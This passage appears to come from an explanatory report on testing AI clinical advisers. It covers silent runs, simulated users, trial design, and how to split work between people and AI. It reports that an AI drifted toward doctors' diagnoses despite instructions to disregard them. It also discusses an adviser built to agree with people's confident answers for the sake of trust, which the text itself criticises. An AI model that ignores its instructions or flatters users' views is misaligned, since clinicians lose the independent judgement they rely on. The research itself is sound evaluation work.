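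A silent run can reveal that an adviser flags the wrong patients, and discovering this before a trial costs much less than discovering it afterwards. In the Nanjing trial of kidney alerts, Li and colleagues randomised 4,536 patients but could analyse only 2,208, because the software could not reliably exclude patients who did not meet the trial's criteria.

A silent run has to be long to test advice on rare conditions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at a London children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions. That may be plenty for testing predictions of length of stay, which every patient has, but it would include only about 21 cases of a condition that affects 2% of patients. If a model detected 17 of those cases, its measured sensitivity would be 81%, with a 95% confidence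 interval from about 60% to 92%.

Someone independent should settle disagreements between the adviser and the staff, because the staff may be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which an AI and human reviewers extracted quality measures from hospital records, and the humans had made the mistake in nearly half of the discrepancies. A hospital can also use silent mode to test updates by running the old and new versions side by side and listing the cases that only the old one gets right.

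Since nobody sees the advice, silent mode can't show whether people will defer to it, stop looking for themselves or tire of it. It is also of little use when a general-purpose assistant needs someone to type a question, though an assistant can still silently draft replies to messages that patients have already sent.

### Simulated users

Developers often test assistants by having a language model play the user, which costs much less than recruiting people. When Bean and colleagues tried this with their medical scenarios, the simulated users' results did not predict how well real participants performed.

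Newer simulators are still poor substitutes for real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and to stay polite when things went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. If simulated patients likewise volunteer every symptom, testing a medical assistant with them won't show what happens when real patients leave some out. Telling one simulator to behave more like the people in the study improved some of its habits but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

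Simulators also represent some people less accurately than others. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Success rates with simulated users differed from the rates with real users by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Some of this error may be chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs per task, then compared people's results with those same runs.

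A simulated user would have to trust advice about as much as people do to predict impairment. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared models with people who had read the beginning of an AI's answer and chosen whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the answer began confidently, people relied on it 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject. One model relied on it 0% to 30% of the time and another 86% to nearly 100%. The closest model's rates were still off by 22.5 percentage points on average, and its predictions of the differences between subjects were less accurate than assuming there were none. The comparison rests on one human study, and the models were open ones of modest ability by current standards, so stronger models might do better.

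*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that combining simulators with different habits matched real users more closely than using one alone, but a large gap remained. Simulators can also share errors. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) used six models to simulate survey respondents in 12 countries, and 58% of the variation in their errors was common to all six. Even a little human data can help. Correcting the estimates with real answers from seven countries reduced the average error in the other five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points.

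Developers can't fully rely on the usual checks of a simulator's quality either. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work. Four existing sets of checks each caught six or fewer, while a new set caught all ten. None of the six simulators they then compared did best at all three levels of the new test.

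Simulated users are most useful for finding failures before anyone recruits human participants. If an assistant can't help a simulated user who is patient, cooperative and explains everything, it will probably fail with real users too, but success with that simulated user is much weaker evidence that it will help real ones.

### Testing the people who will use it

The next test is a controlled study in which the intended users judge some cases with the adviser and some without it. The adviser should be wrong about as often as it was in silent mode, because people adjust their trust to the errors they see.

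When a study uses a realistic error rate, wrong advice is rare, so its effect is hard to measure precisely. Suppose 40 radiologists judge 100 cases each, half of them with an adviser that is right 95% of the time. Only 100 of the 2,000 judgements made with advice would involve wrong advice. The study could estimate the effect of right advice to within about 2.5 percentage points, but the effect of wrong advice only to within about 13, and less precisely still if some radiologists are more easily misled than others. Researchers can add a second round with extra errors, as long as it comes after the realistic round, so that the extra errors can't affect people's trust in the adviser during that round. They can then weight the effects of right and wrong advice by the adviser's real error rate to estimate whether it helps overall.

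An average can conceal the reason for a loss, so the results should be split by whether the advice was right and how confident it was. Different patterns point to different causes:

| With the adviser, people... | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Do worse when it gives a middling probability | Double-counted evidence |
| Do worse when it is wrong | Deference to wrong advice |
| Spend less time and miss things they would have found alone | Reduced effort |
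| Spend more time without becoming more accurate | Cost of checking the advice |
| Find more disease, much of it slow-growing | Possible overdiagnosis |

If people judge the same cases twice, they may remember their first answers. A *washout period* is a gap between the two sessions that gives them time to forget. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found gaps ranging from one week to six months. Four of the studies it reviewed had no gap, and another four did not report how they dealt with the problem.

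A gap of a day or two between reading sessions is probably too short. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), 33 radiologists read ten chest X-rays and then, typically about 35 hours later, another 12, six of them from patients in the first session. They said they remembered half of the repeat patients, but also 20% of the new ones, so some of the apparent memory was guesswork. The repeat patients' second X-rays were follow-up images. Most studies of AI show identical images again, and these might be easier to recognise.

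If everyone works without the adviser first, as in the study by Taib and colleagues, practice or a change of mood can look like an effect of the advice, even after a washout period. A *crossover* design avoids this by varying the order. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, each reader judged half the cases with AI and half without, then swapped the halves a month later. The study of brain aneurysms used a similar design, with an average gap of 45 days.

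Some studies show the advice immediately after a person's first answer. This reveals who changed their mind, but it can't detect whether the advice makes people put in less effort, because they have already done the work before they see it. If people will see the advice before answering once the system is deployed, the test should show it to them at that point too.

### Why laboratory readers behave differently

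People may also behave differently because they know they are in a study. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists read mammograms less accurately in a laboratory than radiologists had in the clinic, and their results varied more. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced readers with no limit on recalls recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of women, compared with the usual 10% for a first screening in Australia. They may have been less careful because they knew that no real woman would be recalled, or they may have expected more cancers than usual. They also lacked the women's earlier images and medical histories.

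Differences between the laboratory and the clinic can make an AI adviser look better than it is. If radiologists working alone do worse than usual in the laboratory, the AI has more room to help. Studies also tend to include a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees, so the AI's flags are right more often and radiologists have more reason to trust them. The difference in performance with and without the adviser is more reliable than either result alone, but only if the laboratory affects both in the same way.

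Where possible, researchers should give participants their usual information and time limits and keep the disease about as common as it is in practice. Even then, a study lasting a few days won't detect alert fatigue or fading skill, and it can't show whether patients benefit.

### A randomised trial with hidden alerts

Showing that an AI adviser benefits patients usually requires a randomised trial in routine care. The trial can begin in one or two wards and expand if there is no early sign of harm. In the control group, the adviser should run without showing staff its advice, as it did in the American kidney-alert trial. The software then identifies the same kind of patient in both groups, so researchers can compare what happens with and without the advice.

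Asking for consent can spoil this comparison. Wilson and colleagues obtained a waiver of consent for their trial of alerts about drugs, partly because asking patients to join a study of kidney injury would have alerted people to the injury. A waiver also requires the trial to pose minimal risk, so researchers need a plan for detecting harm.

The hardest part is enrolling enough patients. Suppose 8.6% of patients die without alerts, as in the two non-teaching hospitals in the kidney-alert trial, and researchers want to detect a rise to 10.6%. They want 80% *power*, meaning that the trial would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five, and they accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The number of patients needed in each group is:

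n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With death rates of 0.086 and 0.106, the formula gives about 3,400 patients per group, or 6,800 in all. Detecting a rise of one percentage point instead of two would take about 13,000 per group.

Smaller trials can easily miss a rise that would kill one extra patient in 50:

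| Patients per group | Chance of detecting a rise from 8.6% to 10.6% | Rise that remains possible if 8.6% die in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | Up to 7.8 points |
| 450 | 17% | Up to 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 33% | Up to 2.5 points |
| 3,400 | 80% | Up to 1.3 points |

Several trials of kidney alerts have been small. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Value of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury in high-risk wards*, assigned 467 patients to alerts and 408 to usual care. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* reports a trial with 100 patients in each group. Staff documented the kidney injury for 40% of patients in the alert group and 25% in the other. That trial was large enough to detect a change in documentation, but too small to show that the alerts were safe. A small pilot is still useful for finding technical faults and measuring how staff respond, as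 long as nobody treats "no significant difference in deaths" as evidence of safety.

### Results by site and rules for stopping

An AI adviser that is harmless on average can still be harmful in one kind of hospital. A trial would need 3,400 patients per group from non-teaching hospitals to detect the same two-point rise there. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which kinds of site to compare. If they instead test each of six hospitals separately at the 5% level, there is a 26% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference even if the alerts have no effect anywhere. A worrying result at one site therefore doesn't prove harm, but it is a reason to pause and investigate there.

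A trial also needs a rule for when to stop. Halfway through the trial described above, each group would have 1,700 patients and, if the alerts did nothing, about 146 deaths. If the researchers paused the trial when the alert group had at least 32 more deaths than the control group, they would wrongly halt about 2.5% of trials of harmless alerts and catch a real two-point rise in the death rate slightly more than half the time. Checking more often catches harm sooner but causes more false alarms. With five equally spaced checks, each equally strict, the chance of wrongly halting the trial rises to about 7%.

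Many trials demand stronger evidence to stop early for benefit than for harm, because continuing with a harmful adviser can kill patients, while stopping a harmless one mainly loses information. Deaths accumulate too slowly to reveal some dangers in time, so the stopping rule should also list events that trigger an immediate review. The ethics board that halted the trial of the nearly hard-stop alert acted after four delayed treatments, long before a count of deaths could have shown a problem.

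### When advice about one patient affects another

Randomising patients works badly if the same doctor treats both groups, because alerts about some patients can change how the doctor treats the rest. If the alerts raise the death rate by two percentage points and half of that effect spills over to the control group, the measured difference will be only one point. The trial would then need about 14,000 patients per group to detect the difference, and it would still underestimate the harm by half.

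Spillover can also make alerts look better than they are. If nurses spend more time on patients with alerts and less on everyone else, patients in the control group may do worse because of the alerts, and this harm would appear in the trial results as a benefit.

A *cluster* trial randomises whole wards or hospitals, so that nobody works under both conditions. Researchers can then count outcomes for every patient on a ward, including those the adviser never flagged. The drawback is that patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. The number of patients needed grows by a factor of:

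1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 200 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is 2.99, and the trial needs about 10,200 patients per group, or 51 wards. That is three times as many patients as an ordinary trial needs, but fewer than the 14,000 needed when half the effect spills over. In a cluster trial with few wards, the groups can also be unequal by chance, as may have happened in the trial of AI alerts that Kane-Gill describes.

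In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every ward starts without the adviser, and wards switch to it in a random order on fixed dates until all of them have it. This suits a hospital that has already decided to introduce the adviser but can't do so everywhere at once. The months with the adviser come later on average than the months without it, so a flu season or a new treatment can distort the result unless the analysis accounts for changes over time. Each step also exposes more patients to the adviser, so it should depend on a check for harm.

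If randomisation is impossible, Poursoltan and colleagues suggest designs such as comparing patients just above and just below an alert threshold, as researchers did to study kidney alerts in Wales.

### Withholding advice after launch

Once everyone has the adviser, ordinary monitoring can make it look inaccurate even when it is useful, as in the cancer model example. If 20% of flagged patients would deteriorate without help, and staff who see the alerts prevent half of those cases, the adviser's positive predictive value appears to fall from 20% to 10%.

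A hospital can keep a fair comparison by randomly withholding advice in a small share of cases, say 5%. About 20% of those patients would still deteriorate, which shows that the predictions remain accurate and that the alerts help.

Detecting harm this way takes many cases. To detect the rise in the death rate from 8.6% to 10.6%, a hospital that withheld advice from 5% of patients would need about 32,800 patients, of whom only about 1,640 would go without advice. An evenly split trial would need 6,800. Effects on more frequent outcomes can be detected sooner. Detecting whether the adviser raises staff's accuracy from 75% to 80% would take about 12,300 cases, including 615 without advice.

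Staff need to know when the adviser is off, or they may take a lack of advice to mean that all is well. Randomly withholding advice is also hard to justify once good evidence shows that the advice saves lives. The method suits advisers whose benefit is uncertain, and most advisers in use are of this kind.

The comparison can overstate the adviser's benefit if people lose skill. Suppose staff were right 80% of the time before launch, and are now right 80% of the time with the adviser and 70% without it. Comparing against the withheld cases suggests a benefit of 10 points, although staff with the adviser are no more accurate than they were before launch. The hospital can discover this only if it measured its staff's unaided accuracy before launch and keeps measuring it.

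Published research rarely includes such measurements. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, examined 275 publications and could verify measures of workflow or human response, such as how often staff overrode alerts, in only 13 (4.7%). Another 249 described a real-world setting without such a measure. The true share is probably higher, since 169 of the publications were reviews and the count relied largely on titles and abstracts. Even if all 13 were among the 106 primary studies, they would make up only 12% of those studies.

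### What regulators and reporting guidelines require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and courts, so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, until as late as August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Neither article requires anyone to measure whether the overseers make better decisions with the system than without it.

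In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The law doesn't require evidence that they actually review it.

For devices that the Food and Drug Administration does regulate, its 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing at least 15 people from each group of users. A test of that size has a 96% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in five, such as a confusing screen, but it is far too small to measure a modest loss of accuracy. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the agency's guidance recommends comparing how well people read the images with and without the software. That comparison still doesn't measure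 what happens to patients.

Reporting guidelines cover users in more detail. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, early clinical studies that follow the DECIDE-AI guideline should examine automation bias, overrides and unintended effects on workflow. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of randomised trials and CONSORT-AI their results, and under both, researchers should describe how people interact with the AI and how they handle its errors. These guidelines improve what researchers report, but they don't require hospitals to run trials. Poursoltan and colleagues add that the guidelines don't explain how to learn from routine use after launch, when staff have adapted to the adviser and its alerts have changed the outcomes it predicts.

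### A checklist

| Stage | What to do | Reconsider if | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | Count alerts per person per shift, the share that are true and the share that tell staff something new; check accuracy by patient group | Few alerts are new, or they leave nothing useful to do | How people will respond |
| Simulated users (assistants only) | Look for conversations that break down | The assistant fails even with cooperative users | What real people will leave out, and how far they will trust it |
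| User study | Include unaided work and the real error rate; vary the order; record time; split results by whether the advice was right and how confident it was | People do worse overall, or on the cases where mistakes are most serious | Alert fatigue, fading skill and patient outcomes |
| Randomised trial | Run silent alerts for the control group; calculate the sample size for harm; choose site comparisons and stopping rules in advance; randomise wards if effects may spill over | The trial reaches a stopping rule, or one kind of site looks worse | Rare harms, and slow ones such as overdiagnosis |
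| After launch | Withhold advice at random in a few cases and tell staff when it is off; retest people's unaided skill; run each update silently first | The benefit disappears, or unaided skill falls below its level before launch | Long-term outcomes, unless someone follows patients for years |

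## Dividing the work between people and AI to avoid the loss

When a test shows that people do worse with an adviser, an organisation can try to improve the advice or warn people about its errors. It can also change who decides. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, and the AI gives a confident answer on 700 of them. With invented accuracy figures, the options might compare like this:

| Who decides | 700 scans where the AI is confident | 300 scans where it is unsure | All scans |
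|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with advice | 88% | 70% | 82.6% |
| Radiologist alone | 85% | 80% | 83.5% |
| AI alone | 95% | 65% | 86.0% |
| AI for the 700, radiologist alone for the 300 | 95% | 80% | 90.5% |

Withholding the AI's advice removes the loss. Sending each scan to either a radiologist or the AI, whichever handles it better, improves performance much more, and radiologists read 700 fewer scans. Another option is to have a person and the AI answer separately, then combine their answers.

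### Sending each X-ray to a radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues used the results of their X-ray experiment to work out the best way to route cases. For each level of the AI's probability, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who could see the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, roughly what they had paid. From the participants' treatment recommendations, they estimated that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed diagnosis. Nobody knows what a missed diagnosis costs in dollars, so they repeated the calculation for a range of values.

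For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. At $100 per missed diagnosis, a radiologist's $10 reading is worthwhile only if such readings prevent the equivalent of ten missed diagnoses per 100 patients, and unaided radiologists still made errors equivalent to about 12. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Dividing cases to minimize the loss from errors also saved about half the cost of radiologists' time.

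Radiologists assisted by AI were rarely the best choice. Even where the AI's prediction helped them, the AI alone usually did better. Where the AI was unsure, radiologists working alone did best. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own, assisted radiologists would have been the best choice for many more cases, so better training could change how the cases should be divided.

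This was a calculation, and nobody has tried the routing in a clinic. The calculation also covers only one condition at a time. If a radiologist must open the X-ray anyway to check for something else, letting the AI decide about airspace opacity saves little time. Radiologists who know they receive only the difficult cases might also read them differently.

An organisation needs its own data to decide which cases the AI can handle. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes having experts grade some of the AI's answers, then using the grades to set a rule for which answers can go out without review. The rule keeps the error rate among those answers below a chosen limit.

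### A second person to break ties

Routing by the AI's confidence fails when the AI is confidently wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that checks every AI answer against a person's. The person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

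The researchers simulated the tiebreaker method by pairing up people's unaided answers from ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. They compared its accuracy with that of people who had received AI advice. The method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the datasets were pooled.

The two methods resolve disagreements very differently:

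| When the first person and the AI disagree | Tiebreaker | Person with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right: share of final answers that follow it | 71% | 34% |
| AI is wrong: share of final answers that reject it | 47% | 80% |

People who received the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend, so they sided with a correct AI twice as often. But cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, and tiebreakers frequently made the same mistake independently.

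The tiebreaker method gained 10.4 points over giving advice on the cases the AI got right and lost 11.9 points on those the AI got wrong. On the cases the AI got wrong, the method also did 17.2 points worse than people working without AI. It did better than advice overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. With these gains and losses, the method beats advice whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. This comparison counts every error equally, and the method's advantage would disappear if errors on the cases the AI gets wrong were about three times as serious as the others.

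The method also needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases. Some of the gain may come from this extra work, since the people who received AI advice had no second reader. In European breast screening, where two radiologists already read each mammogram, the method would save work instead.

The method's results depend heavily on the tiebreaker's skill. In five datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare individuals, the method beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the tiebreaker was a high performer, but did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice when the tiebreaker was a low performer. It also did worse than some forms of advice with explanations in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

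### Who should give an opinion first

Many doctors will want to discuss a case with an AI rather than submit a separate answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI analyses the case first. They gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before forming their own, while others entered their own answers first. In both groups, the AI could then compare the two analyses and criticise each diagnosis.

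| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better than doctors with ordinary resources, but the three-point difference between them could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The AI did very well on these cases, so doctors who deferred to it would have benefited. The opposite order might work better on cases the AI gets wrong, so the result doesn't show that seeing the AI's opinion first is generally safer.

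The 75% baseline comes from the doctors who assessed the case before consulting the AI, so a second look at the case may explain part of their improvement. After they consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

When doctors answered first, the AI couldn't influence their diagnoses, but their diagnoses influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The AI's instructions were to disregard the doctor's answers. To get two independent opinions, a hospital would have to keep the doctor's answer out of the AI's input until the AI had finished.

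### An adviser that agrees when people feel sure

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) propose leaving decisions to the person and changing the AI adviser. They cite evidence that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and then ignore it when they need help.

In this model, people keep their own answer when they feel sure. When they feel unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases they feel sure about. Suppose that on the unsure cases, people alone are right 50% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI agrees with them on 90% of the sure cases, they follow it 90% of the time when unsure and get 77% of the unsure cases right. If it agrees on only 60%, they get 68% right.

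The proposal is to train one model to predict what people will say when they feel sure, and another to give the correct answer when they feel unsure. For each case, the person sees the answer from whichever model is more confident.

In a test with pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects, people alone were right 65.1% of the time, teams with a standard AI 69.1%, and teams with the switching AI 75.1%. But Amin and colleagues simulated the teams' decisions using the same model of trust that they had used to design the switching AI, so the result shows only that the design works if people behave as the model assumes. The switching AI alone was right 82.6% of the time, so an organisation that could let it decide would do better without the person.

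An adviser that repeats people's confident mistakes can't correct them. In the model this does no harm, because people who feel sure ignore advice anyway. But real people sometimes reconsider when someone disagrees, and an adviser that agrees for the sake of trust takes away that chance.

### Why no fixed rule is always safe

A simple rule for combining two good predictions, such as following whoever is more confident, can do worse than either prediction alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes or no. Unless such a rule nearly always follows the same party, it does worse than the least accurate party on some sets of cases.

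The construction in their proof gives a small example with 34 cases. The rule in the last column follows whoever is further from 50%, and averaging the two probabilities gives the same answers:

| Cases | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Truth | Person alone | AI alone | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | Yes | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | No | Wrong | Right | Right |
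| 12 | 0% | 20% | No | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | Yes | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | No | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 12 | 20% | 0% | No | Right | Right | Right |
| Total right | | | | 29 | 29 | 28 |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. For example, the person gives a probability of 60% to five cases, and three of them are "yes". Yet the rule does worse than either party alone. In the six cases where one party gives 60% and the other 20%, the truth is always "yes", which neither could know from their own record. A rule that answered "yes" to those six would get all 34 cases right. To find it, someone would need past records of both parties' predictions and the true answers. In another set of cases, the same pair of predictions might always mean "no".

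By the theorem, a rule that normally follows one party can safely switch to the other only when the other is completely certain, because a calibrated prediction of 0% or 100% is never wrong. In practice, this suggests giving one party the decision and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes.

The theorem doesn't establish how often a rule will fail. It covers the tiebreaker method, which always gives the same answer as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, yet that method still beat advice in ten datasets. The theorem doesn't apply to rules that learn from joint records or use details of the case itself. Peng and colleagues leave open whether it extends to questions with more than two answers, which restrictions on the cases would make a fixed rule safe, and what happens under most other ways of scoring errors. If the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging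 never does worse than the less accurate party.

Learning from joint records helps only if people's mistakes differ enough from the AI's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models' errors on forecasting questions do not naturally differ from people's in the way needed for a gain, and that prompting did little to change this.

### The dispute over removing the person

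The case for letting the AI decide alone rests on measured accuracy. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show that if the final answer never changes when the person and the AI agree, the team beats the AI only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. The paper's counts for seven clinical datasets imply that people were right in 39% to 49% of overrides in the four where the team did worse than the AI, and in 59% to 83% in the three where the team beat both the AI and the person working alone. Banning overrides would have raised accuracy in the first four, but all four used simulated AIs. In both datasets with a real AI, the team did better than either the person or the AI alone.

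Critics of full automation reply that accuracy on past cases may not last. A hospital might buy a new scanner or start to see different patients, and the AI could fail without anyone noticing. But a person who reviews every answer may defer to the AI and not notice either. It could work better to have people read a random sample of scans without the AI. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 scans a week, people read 50 of them this way, and their readings reveal every AI error in the sample. If an alarm goes off at six or more errors, and the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the alarm has a 78% chance of going off in the first week, compared with 4% in a normal week. The AI would still make about 100 extra errors that week, so sampling isn't enough where a single error can be fatal.

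People may also know things that the AI does not, which is a reason to keep them involved. This reason is stronger for facts that nobody writes down, such as how a patient looks compared with yesterday. It is weaker for the clinical histories that helped radiologists in the X-ray experiment, because another AI could read those written records, although Agarwal and colleagues note that privacy law and logistics make them hard to obtain for training. Even when only the person has the information, they have to use it well, and the data on overrides show that people often don't.

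Greater accuracy doesn't answer the objection about accountability. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be legally and ethically responsible for a decision. Defenders of automation can reply that the law could hold the hospital or the developer responsible instead. A doctor who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day without time to examine them takes the blame but has little control over them. The tiebreaker method avoids this problem because a person reached every final answer without seeing the AI's.

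An organisation that automates a task may lose the people who could do it when the AI fails. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "we should stop training radiologists now", because AI would surpass them within five years. Ten years later, radiologists would still handle up to half the cases under the division that Agarwal and colleagues calculated. Training a radiologist takes years, so a hospital that stopped too early could not quickly reverse the decision. A hospital could preserve some skill by reserving cases for people to read alone, but patients would be exposed to more errors. If people are right 85% of the time and the AI 95%, the 50 unaided readings a week would add about five errors. Running the AI on those scans afterwards and sending disagreements to a second reader would catch many of those errors and still give people the practice.
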